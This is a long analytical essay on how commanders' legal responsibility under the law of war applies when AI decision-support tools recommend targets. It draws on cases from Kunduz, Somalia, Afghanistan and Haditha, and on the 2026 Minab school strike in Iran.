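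Dereliction of duty is an offence under national military law. It usually means neglecting an assigned task, and it does not require a war crime by subordinates. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list and mistaken the hospital for a building several hundred metres away. The US military found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had committed no war crime, because they had not meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* likewise notes that a commander can violate the law of war without committing a crime under the ICC's definitions.

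The ICRC explains that international law traditionally treats violations as acts of the state, which may have to stop them and compensate the victims. State responsibility doesn't require proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind. A state can also pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655. It never prosecuted anyone from the ship that shot the plane down.

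The saying that a commander answers for everything describes a professional custom. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, because the custom keeps captains attentive. But a criminal court cannot convict on that basis, as the judges in the High Command case made clear.

### When nobody below the commander has committed a crime

Suppose an analyst honestly believes that a building is a weapons store because software has marked it as one. She approves it as a target, and a gun crew destroys it, killing a family. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, but neither she nor the crew intended that, and software can't commit a crime. Command responsibility first requires a crime by subordinates, so it doesn't apply to the commander here.

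Her carelessness would not necessarily change this. The ICC generally requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An analyst might be reckless in this sense if she notices children's bicycles outside the supposed weapons store, realises that it may well be a home and approves it as a target to meet a quota. If her commander knows that staff do this and lets them continue, all four elements could be present. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the analyst noticed, and an approval log might record only that she clicked a button after 20 seconds.

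Article 86 of the protocol is broader because it covers any breach of the treaty and mentions disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. Failing to do everything feasible to verify a target breaches the precautions rule even when it isn't a war crime. A commander who tolerates such failures could therefore lose his post even if no one proves that a subordinate committed a crime.

Scharf and Bazzy would close the gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to "train" a program, by having it designed and tested to comply with the law, and monitor it in use. Any punishment would fall on people. They believe judges could take this approach without entirely new rules.

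This is a useful description of good management but a weak basis for a conviction. Alessandra Spadaro, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, notes that the doctrine requires a complete crime by a punishable subordinate, and that control over a weapon differs from authority over people. She is writing about autonomous weapons, but her objection applies at least as strongly to a program that only gives advice. Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI has no agency or intent. Judges would have to treat an error without a guilty mind as a crime, but the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

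Their other proposal is more promising. It would hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This at least focuses on what a person knew and did. However, accessory liability still requires an underlying crime, and "more likely" could cover nearly any military tool unless courts set a fairly high threshold.

Effective control is easier to establish within a single headquarters, where the commander can order the analysts to slow down, remove them or have them prosecuted. But the head of a targeting cell may have no authority over the aircrew who carry out the strike, and neither the head nor the aircrew commands the contractor who maintains the model. The Halilović case suggests that a court would examine each of these relationships separately, because someone can be important to the process without having the power to punish.

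### What a commander learns from error rates, scores and warnings

A commander can infer from a 10 percent error rate that some recommended targets will be wrong. The rate alone does not show that subordinates are committing crimes, which is what the mental element of command responsibility concerns. A careful staff working with poor intelligence could have the same rate as a staff that approves everything, so the commander would also need to know how many of the wrong recommendations the staff reject.

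The error rate still affects how much checking is necessary. A commander who knows that one target in ten is wrong has a much stronger reason to demand a second source than a commander whose tests have found one error in a thousand.

Confidence scores are harder to interpret. A score of 90 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked that targets with that score are correctly identified nine times out of ten. This match between scores and accuracy, which developers call calibration, can fail when the enemy changes tactics or the program moves to a new city. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on weighing the quality of the sources, data and methods, the remaining uncertainty and other possible explanations. A score alone offers very little of this information. Dwoskin's sources said that senior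 Israeli commanders received reports that did not separate an algorithm's findings from a human source's. If so, the commanders could hardly have weighed the method behind each finding.

Specific warnings carry more legal weight. Suppose the developer promised a 10 percent error rate, but damage assessments find 20 wrong targets in the first 100 strikes. If the promise were accurate and the errors independent, a result that bad would occur about one time in 500. The commander has good reason to think that the tool, or the way his staff use it, is worse than he believed.

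A complaint that analysts approve names without opening the files would matter even more to a prosecutor, because it concerns people's conduct. It resembles the Čelebići example of soldiers who had been drinking before a mission. The commander doesn't know which target will go wrong, but he knows enough to look into what his staff are doing.

The Čelebići ruling may discourage commanders from arranging damage assessments, because the assessments could produce information that counts against them. Under the ICC's "should have known" standard, a commander's failure to arrange them could itself be evidence against him. The ICC standard is therefore probably better suited to software whose mistakes are found only if someone looks for them.

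### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a program identifies 1,000 men as members of an armed group and is wrong about one in ten. An officer reviews each recommendation for 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer described for Lavender, and mostly checks that the target is a man. The officer finishes the list in just over five and a half hours. If the check catches none of the mistakes, the officer approves about 100 misidentified men as targets. That figure excludes anyone who is with them.

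Suppose each review takes ten minutes. The list would take about 167 hours, or a week of work without sleep for one officer and a little over eight hours each for a cell of 20. If these reviews caught 70 percent of the mistakes, about 30 wrong targets would remain. The army would spend about 161 extra hours to remove 70 people from the list, or 2.3 hours of staff time for each of them.

The law requires what is practicable in the circumstances, so no fixed number of seconds makes a review lawful. A commander with 20 analysts and no emergency would find it hard to argue that a ten-minute review was not feasible. The argument would be much stronger if the targets were rocket crews about to fire.

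The commander could also shorten the list. Suppose that 20 of the 500 highest-scoring recommendations are wrong, and 80 of the other 500. Dropping the lower half would remove 80 percent of the mistakes, but also 420 correct targets. Officers quoted in +972 Magazine described their army adding lower-scoring recommendations on days when it was short of targets.

If the commander set the 20-second review policy and approved the list, a prosecutor considering whether she committed a crime would probably look first at her own acts and only then at her supervision of others. Under the Rome Statute, knowledge includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The prosecutor could argue that she knew that about 100 of the 1,000 would be wrong, even though she didn't know which ones.

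Her lawyer would reply that she wanted none of those deaths, that each target was 90 percent likely to be a fighter, and that every large campaign produces some predictable mistakes. Courts normally examine attacks one at a time, which favours the defence. Her position would be much worse if she had shortened the review after learning the error rate, or had known that most of the names from a particular group, such as civil defence workers, were errors. No international court appears to have decided such a case.

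If her staff had introduced the 20-second review without telling her, the case would depend on command responsibility. The prosecutor would have to prove that at least one approval was a crime, that she knew or should have known, and that she did too little about it. The 100 wrong targets would be strong evidence of a bad process but not enough on their own to prove any of these points.

### Whether a commander has to suspend or re-test the tool

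A commander who doubts a system can stop using it, have it tested again, raise its threshold, limit it to certain kinds of target or give the staff more time. The precautions rule is the most direct legal reason to do so. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog about the strike on the school at Minab argues that when an army builds decision-support AI into targeting, the duty to verify targets must include steps to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. This seems right, because a commander who relies on a faulty system to verify targets has not done everything feasible if he could easily have tested it.

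*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that the debate about checking AI-proposed targets has concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. Testing the system deals with problems that operators can't solve by taking more time. For example, if the database is five years out of date, an analyst may read it for an hour and still approve the wrong building.

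Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, borrows from the legal doctrine to describe what human control of an autonomous weapon should involve. Commanders should tell their forces what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. The same practices would suit decision-support AI, with limits on the kinds of target and the age of the data. Command responsibility requires these practices only when they would help to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a commander who followed them could also more easily show that he had taken reasonable measures.

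Suspending the program isn't always the safest choice. If the program is wrong 10 percent of the time and staff working by hand are wrong 15 percent of the time, switching it off would increase the mistakes per target, though the total probably wouldn't increase if the staff then approved far fewer targets. Under the reasoning in Bemba, a commander could try longer reviews first, provided he had grounds to expect them to work. If the mistakes continued, anything short of suspension would become harder to defend.

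Some measures are outside a commander's power. A brigade commander can ignore Maven's recommendations but can't retrain its models, and may need the supplier's help even to test them. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 grew into a confrontation over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for such systems. The law requires only what is within the commander's power, but that usually includes reporting a fault to someone who can fix it.

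### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. This standard mainly concerns whether the attack was lawful, so it applies to the commander's own decisions even when no subordinate did anything wrong. In the Hostages case, an early example, General Lothar Rendulic was charged over his destruction of much of northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him of this charge because, given how the situation looked to him then, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary, even if he was mistaken.

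The Yugoslavia tribunal added a more objective test in Galić. It judged proportionality by whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A sincere but absurd belief therefore doesn't protect a commander from liability.

Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, fears that software will weaken the judgement on which the standard depends. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a reasonable commander as someone who uses training, legal reasoning and a sense of context to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. If a program first estimates three civilian deaths, the commander may stay close to three even after new information points to ten, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Like Vallor, Dorsey warns of deskilling.

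Dorsey sees an earlier form of the problem in the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. The value determines who must approve a strike, but officers can start to treat it as the number of deaths the law allows. The fixed allowances of 15 or 20 civilians that Israeli officers described for junior militants carry the same risk, since 15 deaths could be excessive for one target and not for another.

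Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems can be harmful even when a person makes the final decision. Using Israel's reported practice since October 2023 as a case study, they argue that software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Dorsey adds that target lists can become so long that staff skip verification.

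The reports from Gaza give this argument some support, but the evidence for its psychological claims is weaker. Soldiers showed little automation bias in the experiments, and commanders could anchor on a casualty estimate just as easily if it came from a human expert. Dorsey also goes too far in suggesting that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty, since many models produce probabilities. A more serious problem is that commanders may not know how reliable those probabilities are.

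Software could also make the standard more demanding. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an analysis of US Army artillery, argues that good faith protects commanders from hindsight but also obliges them to consider relevant information they can get and use. Systems such as Maven make more information available. A commander who could once say that nobody had time to find a clinic in the records may lose that excuse when the software can show it in one click. However, it would be unfair to assume that a commander under fire could have used every item in a huge database. Courts would need evidence of what the screen displayed and how long it would have taken to find the rest.

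### Whether existing law is enough

Jenks and Roff (2022) argue that the theory of command responsibility will need to change, because AI-enabled systems will challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" systems did not. The "should have known" standard expects commanders to stay aware enough of their subordinates' actions to notice signs of coming violations. This is harder when a staff approves hundreds of targets a day on grounds that no one can fully reconstruct.

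The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that accountability gaps matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. The Kunduz attack partly supports him, since it killed 42 people and led to no prosecutions, and AI had no reported role in it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that nobody can cleanly compare human warfare with machine warfare when decision-support AI already influences the humans.

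Existing law is adequate for most of what a commander personally does with the software. It already requires him to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and stop crimes he knows about, and a program's advice removes none of these duties. The law is weaker on criminal punishment for careless mistakes, which it has always treated leniently. Software that lets a staff make many more decisions also allows many more careless mistakes, so leniency that was tolerable at 100 strikes a year may not be at 10,000. States could make it a crime to launch an attack with reckless disregard for verification, which would be more honest than treating the program as if it were a soldier.

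### Lawful destruction on a vast scale

Even perfect compliance with the law of war might not prevent enormous harm. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, note that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they were allowed to, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and often because they couldn't find the rest. Decision-support AI makes targets much easier to find, which brings the number attacked closer to the legal maximum.

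The effect can be very large because proportionality applies to each attack separately. Suppose every strike is expected to kill one civilian, and that this is never excessive. Shereshevsky compares 100 targets a year by hand with 50 a day using AI. At those rates, civilian deaths would rise from about 100 a year to more than 18,000. Every commander might have acted reasonably each time, and command responsibility would not apply because no subordinate had committed a crime.

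Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. In a war with intense hostility, an army without the software might cause similar destruction by bombing less selectively. Ammunition, aircraft and political pressure also limit the number of strikes, and an army may run out of important targets. But the argument applies even if the software is accurate and its users are careful, so better testing and longer reviews would not answer it.

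One of their proposals is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support AI. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable. Dorsey's criticism of numerical cutoffs also applies to the fixed number, because officers might treat any harm below it as acceptable. The risk would be smaller if the limit supplemented ordinary case-by-case judgement rather than replacing it.

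Shereshevsky also notes that states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that a defender could exploit the rule by placing more of its fighters among civilians. An army might avoid the stricter rule by claiming that an analyst had found the target without the software's help, so investigators would need reliable records of where each recommendation came from.

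## Group loyalty, silence and what commanders come to know

A commander's legal responsibility for his subordinates' crimes depends partly on what he knew or, at the ICC, should have known about them, but he usually relies on other subordinates to tell him. If nine soldiers search a farm and one of them shoots a prisoner, the other eight may be the only witnesses the army would question, and they may also be the killer's closest friends. Their silence protects the killer, and it may also protect the commander, because he can truthfully say that no warning reached him.

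The 2013 *DLPB Subcommittee Report* of the Defense Legal Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, calls service members the most important "sensors" for learning about civilian casualties. It warns that loyalty within small units can be a powerful reason not to report.

### The Canadian Airborne Regiment in Somalia

On the night of 16 March 1993, Canadian paratroopers in Somalia tortured a bound 16-year-old, Shidane Arone, to death. They belonged to Two Commando, one of three sub-units of the Canadian Airborne Regiment. *Misplaced Loyalties* (Winslow, 2004) examines how loyalty contributed to the breakdown of discipline. Winslow, an anthropologist, interviewed members of the regiment with funding from the public inquiry into the affair.

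There had been many warning signs. In October 1992, before the regiment left Canada, somebody set fire to a duty officer's car, and a search uncovered stolen ammunition. Investigators never found out who had burned the car because nobody in Two Commando would tell them. Officers from the other two commandos told Winslow that they knew about the trouble but considered it "none of their business". Several of Canada's most senior generals later testified that they had not known how poor the regiment's discipline was.

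Bad news can also stop partway up the chain of command. Winslow describes a Canadian company at Bacovici, in the former Yugoslavia, that served under a commanding officer from a different regiment. When some of its soldiers were caught selling goods on the black market, they had to pay their profits into their own regiment's fund, and the commanding officer never heard about it. Someone with authority had evidently dealt with the offence but kept it within the regiment.

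Winslow chose two units where discipline had already collapsed, and close-knit units that behave well don't get public inquiries, so her work explains how loyalty can hide crimes but not how often it does. The Airborne Regiment as a whole was not cohesive, since its three commandos lived apart and were openly hostile to one another. *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), the inquiry's report, covers the commandos' independence in a chapter on the regiment's suitability and cohesion.

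### Would soldiers report a comrade?

In autumn 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, and for the first time asked about battlefield ethics. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, according to a Pentagon panel's report quoted in Time's *If War Is Hell…*.

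The figure for soldiers is uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports 44 percent for the same survey. Unanswered questions may explain the difference, since the 581 soldiers who agreed are 44 percent of all 1,320 but would be 55 percent if only about 1,056 had answered.

The survey used a five-point scale and counted anyone who chose the neutral middle as not willing to report a killing, so not everyone in that group would necessarily cover one up. Officials told the Associated Press in 2007 that they had picked the units with the most combat, and soldiers in quieter places might have answered differently. However, fewer soldiers might report a killing in practice than said they would, because it is much harder to report a friend who may have saved your life than to tick a box on an anonymous form.

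Time suggests that marines put their comrades first while soldiers are more loyal to the institution. The survey can't establish that, because it didn't ask for reasons. The Pentagon panel listed several reasons besides loyalty, including fear for one's career, ignorance of the rules and a feeling that the act was justified.

A second survey in 2007 produced similar answers, and the general commanding one American-led division ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Leaders showed their immediate subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done. Those subordinates then taught the next level down. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues compared two groups of soldiers from the same brigade, 397 who had answered the 2007 survey and 421 who answered about three months after the training.

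| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |

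All these changes except the last were statistically significant. They are impressive for about an hour of film clips, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The soldiers' own leaders had also just told them the expected answers, so some soldiers may have learned only the answers.

Part of the fall in misconduct may reflect less fighting. Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that PTSD did not predict mistreatment once they took combat into account. About 50 percent of the first group, surveyed after three or four months in Iraq, had been attacked or ambushed since the deployment began. The figure for the second group was 51 percent after roughly eleven months, so the later months were probably quieter. Less fighting does not explain as well why the second group was more willing to report comrades, especially since troops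 across Iraq who had been there longer were less willing. The training probably did change attitudes, though more than a third of the soldiers still didn't say they would report a killing.

### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

Australia's inquiry into its special forces describes silence in more detail than the Canadian case does. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force interviewed 423 witnesses and found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, most of them involving prisoners (IGADF, 2020). "Credible information" means reasonable grounds for suspicion, not a finding of guilt.

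The inquiry placed most of the blame on a few patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. Some allegedly ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then put a weapon or radio, called a "throwdown", beside the body to make the victim look like a fighter. A new soldier in the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS) saw his patrol commander as a "demigod" who could end his career. The young officers nominally in charge usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, and could not see what happened inside a compound.

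Headquarters received a great many written reports, but much of their content was misleading. Staff at the base thought it disloyal to doubt men who were risking their lives. They routinely embellished reports with standard phrases so that headquarters would not ask questions, often without knowing that the patrol had lied to them. Officers who looked into Afghan complaints tended to dismiss them as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, adds that the inconclusive results were then used to deflect claims that anything was wrong.

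The inquiry found no evidence that commanders at troop level or above had known about the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them, and it found that they had not failed to take reasonable steps. But it held that troop, squadron and task group commanders bore "moral command responsibility" for what happened under their command, regardless of what they knew. It assigned greater responsibility to commanders in Australia who had encouraged a "warrior culture" in the SAS. It exempted higher headquarters, which had no operational command over the task group.

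Its reasoning about what commanders knew seems generous to them on one point. By late 2012, officers at troop level and possibly squadron level suspected or knew that soldiers carried throwdowns, but thought they were used to avoid questions about lawful shootings. An officer who knows that patrols plant evidence has little reason to trust their other reports. A prosecutor using the "should have known" standard could argue that what these officers knew or suspected was enough warning to investigate.

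### What happened to the soldiers and officers

Police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier, in April 2026. He faces charges of murdering, or ordering the murder of, five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. He denies killing anyone unlawfully (The New Daily, *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues*, 2026). Another soldier, Oliver Schulz, faces a murder charge (Michael West Media, *Afghan command avoids accountability as ADF brass ducks for cover*). Some mid-ranking commanders lost their distinguished service medals.

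The independent panel that oversaw the military's reforms rejected the idea that senior commanders should escape accountability. It warned that commanders' refusal to accept responsibility had caused "anger and bitter resentment" among troops and veterans, according to The Australian's *Diggers' fury as commanders duck responsibility for war crimes, report warns* (2024). So the way an army treats its commanders after a crime can damage vertical cohesion. The Australian Department of Defence says it has addressed all of the inquiry's 143 recommendations that were within its remit.

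A second inquiry examined the culture in which officers had exercised command and made 42 findings. According to IGADF, the inquiry did not find that commanders at any level had known of war crimes or reasonably suspected them. IGADF (2026) also describes a complaint that the first inquiry had misused its powers and harmed witnesses psychologically. Two outside reviewers, one of them a former chief justice of Tasmania, rejected the allegations.

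Two inquiries have cleared the officers of knowing what the patrols kept quiet about, but both relied partly on what members of the same force were willing to tell them. If the officers had known and kept quiet as successfully as the patrols did, the inquiries might have reached much the same findings. The first inquiry acknowledged that witnesses had probably withheld some information from it.

Silence can also start with a commander. In 2005, American marines killed 24 civilians at Haditha in Iraq after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. Prosecutors alleged that the battalion commander had neither investigated the deaths nor reported them properly. According to Time's extracts from a Pentagon report, the commander had to retire but received no criminal penalty, and the squad leader pleaded guilty only to negligent dereliction of duty. The maximum confinement for that offence was three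 months, and the report's panel wanted to increase it.

### Leaders and the norms of the group

This does not mean that armies should keep their soldiers from becoming close. The Australian inquiry found no consistent pattern of misconduct in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which did similar work to the SAS in the same war. It attributed the difference to commando officers staying in practical command of operations, whereas SAS sergeants and corporals had sidelined their officers. This is some of the best available evidence that vertical cohesion restrains misconduct. But the inquiry acknowledged that it might have been less successful at breaking the commandos' silence, and a very loyal unit would look innocent if its members stayed silent about misconduct.

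Winslow saw a similar contrast on a later visit to Canadian troops in the former Yugoslavia. In units that were doing well, experienced sergeants worked alongside young soldiers, and senior officers visited even the most isolated posts almost every week. Their presence probably deterred misconduct and gave them a chance to notice things that nobody would have reported. Her observations come from one field trip that the military helped arrange, so they are suggestive at most.

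American officials have sometimes given leadership too much credit. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) quotes the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, who said leaders had kept troops with hostile attitudes from acting on them. But 10 percent of the troops surveyed for that assessment said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. The training that Warner and colleagues assessed taught soldiers that high unit cohesion protects against misconduct, but the study did not test this claim because it did not measure cohesion.

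A group's expectations of its members probably matter more than how close they are. One Canadian soldier told Winslow that if a man everyone admired incited the group to racist behaviour, the others would follow even if they disagreed. Presumably they would also follow an admired sergeant who insisted on reporting every beating. Two Commando adopted the Confederate flag, while Three Commando, in the same regiment, had the motto "never pass a fault". That norm seems to have had limits, since officers outside Two Commando considered its faults none of their business.

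Researchers could test this by surveying whole squads, measuring separately how close the members are and whether they think their sergeant would want a killing reported. If the norm matters more than closeness, the closest squads should be the most willing to report when they think their sergeant would want it, and the least willing when they think the sergeant would not.

### What a targeting log could tell a commander

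These studies concern foot patrols, prisoners and violence at close range, so applying them to a targeting cell is inference. The closest evidence comes from helmet cameras. Some Australian soldiers wore their own in Afghanistan, and the footage unintentionally exposed at least one apparent war crime. The inquiry thought official helmet cameras might do more than any other single measure to ensure that soldiers used force lawfully.

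Targeting software could keep a comparable record without anybody deciding to film. Its log might show who approved each target, when, and whether they opened the photographs first. Members of a patrol can agree on a story about a dead prisoner, but an analyst can't easily explain away a record that she approved 300 names in under two hours. Her commander could learn this from the log without asking her colleagues to inform on her.

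The log would also make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance, because a log stored on the headquarters' own system arguably counts as a report under the Hostages ruling. A commander who never opened it would have a weaker claim of ignorance than an Australian officer who was on a hillside while his patrol was inside a compound.

However, people who know what a log measures can learn to produce entries that look right. Analysts can leave a file open without reading it if reviewers look for short viewing times. When the software requires a reason, they can paste in the sentence that worked last time, as the Australian staff did with their standard phrases.

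A log of approvals also can't show what a strike actually did. An American general told the Pentagon panel about an air strike on a man planting a bomb in an isolated spot in Afghanistan. The unit had judged the risk to civilians to be zero. In the 45 seconds between the order and the strike, a girl on a bicycle rode into the blast area, and she was killed. The unit at first rejected a local official's report of her death. A log would have recorded a proper estimate and approval, and might have made the unit more certain that the official was wrong.

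Warnings may also be in the log but very hard to find. Suppose a cell approves 400 targets a day, or 12,000 a month, and in six cases an analyst has noted that the building might be a school. A program that searches for suspicious entries finds five of the six but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The commander gets about 605 alerts, only five of them real warnings. An officer who checks the first hundred will probably find one real warning or none, and may well stop reading. In court, the commander could say that he never saw the warnings, but the prosecutor could reply that he had designed a system in which nobody would see them.

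Who can read a log matters as much as what it records. Australian patrols kept information to themselves, and a headquarters could do the same by classifying its logs or limiting who may search them. If only the officer who set the quota has full access, the only person who can read the whole log is the one with the most to lose from reading it. The Pentagon panel recommended that investigators of civilian casualties come from a higher headquarters or from outside the unit's immediate area, and the same rule would suit reviewers of targeting logs.

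A commander who had approved a practice himself, as Israeli commanders reportedly did with the automatic use of Lavender's lists, would learn little about it from logs. An outside investigator might still need a log to prove that he knew.

Constant recording could even give analysts a new reason to keep quiet. An analyst who types "not sure about this one" and then approves the target has written evidence against herself, so she may voice her doubts only off the record. The Pentagon panel similarly noticed that labelling an incident as a possible violation of the law of war discouraged people from reporting it. It recommended that units report every civilian casualty first and decide separately whether it might be a crime. A commander could treat logged doubts in the same way, by checking a random sample every week and thanking the analysts who had raised them. Because the check would apply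 to everyone, it would not single anyone out for blame, whereas in the Australian task group even asking a question could seem disloyal.

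## The Minab school strike as a test case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst had questioned whether the building was the military site listed in the target data, but it remained a target.

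Silence among colleagues can't fully explain this case, because someone had spoken up. The published accounts are detailed enough to compare other explanations and test the main legal routes, although most of their information about decisions inside the military comes from anonymous officials.

### The building, the missiles and the dead

The school shares a block with a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the building once belonged to that base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. A satellite image from December 2025, analysed by Amnesty International (2026), shows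 people in front of the building.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, still coded the building as part of the base. Central Command's officers reportedly turned that entry into coordinates without checking it against current imagery. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), the military "continued" to revalidate the school as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. "Outdated" may therefore be too mild a word for the entry, because it suggests that nobody had looked at it for years. The analyst's note was reportedly in a tool with no link to the target database, so the people who revalidated the school may never have seen it. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, also describes flaws in the DIA's databases and a delayed move from an old one to its replacement.

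The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Accounts differ on how many there were. Just Security describes three strikes in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Another account describes two missiles hitting the school, and four months after the attack Associated Press (2026) reported only "at least one".

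Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the final count by Minab's prosecutor, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 in March. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), and American senators repeated that figure in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, for a total of 182.

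The two lowest death counts are probably the most accurate. They nearly agree, and the prosecutor counted fewer deaths than his government's own media reported, even though that government has a motive to exaggerate. His count includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

### Five possible causes

Officials, journalists and critics have blamed the strike on old data, a skipped check, haste, AI and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. More than one of these may have contributed, so it helps to ask of each whether the school would have survived without it.

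| Possible cause | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Old data | The school would not have been a target |
| Skipped check | Somebody would probably have noticed the playground |
| Staff cuts | Unclear, since the staff might not have reviewed this target |
| Haste | Commanders would have had less reason to skip the check |
| AI | The wrong entry would still have been in the database |

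Old data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. A preliminary military inquiry pointed to it within two weeks, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common human error. The Washington Post (2026) separately reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. An outdated map also reportedly led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Every large target database contains some old entries, so armies check targets again before a strike. Old data therefore explains how the school became a target, but not why nobody removed it from the list.

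Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers usually recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of images to look for changes. Albergotti's sources include former officials explaining normal practice, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab. Albergotti thought reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

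Later reporting by CNN makes that hard to accept. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

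Haste is a weaker excuse for this target than for most, because a school doesn't move and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. The pressure apparently came from the number of targets. Suppose that 1,000 targets carried a warning and that each took half an hour to check against a recent picture. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. These figures are invented, but if the real ones were at all similar, the check would have taken Central Command about a day.

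The evidence on staff cuts is suggestive but doesn't yet connect them to this strike. The Intercept (2026) quotes an official who said that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Ten people would have needed 50 hours each to check the 1,000 targets in the example, so the full team could not have replaced ordinary verification, though it might have insisted that verification be done. The cuts have more clearly damaged follow-up after strikes. Admiral Cooper, Central Command's chief, told senators in May that 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation. The UN mission also examined a deadly strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, and Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) puts the toll of the two attacks at 178 or more.

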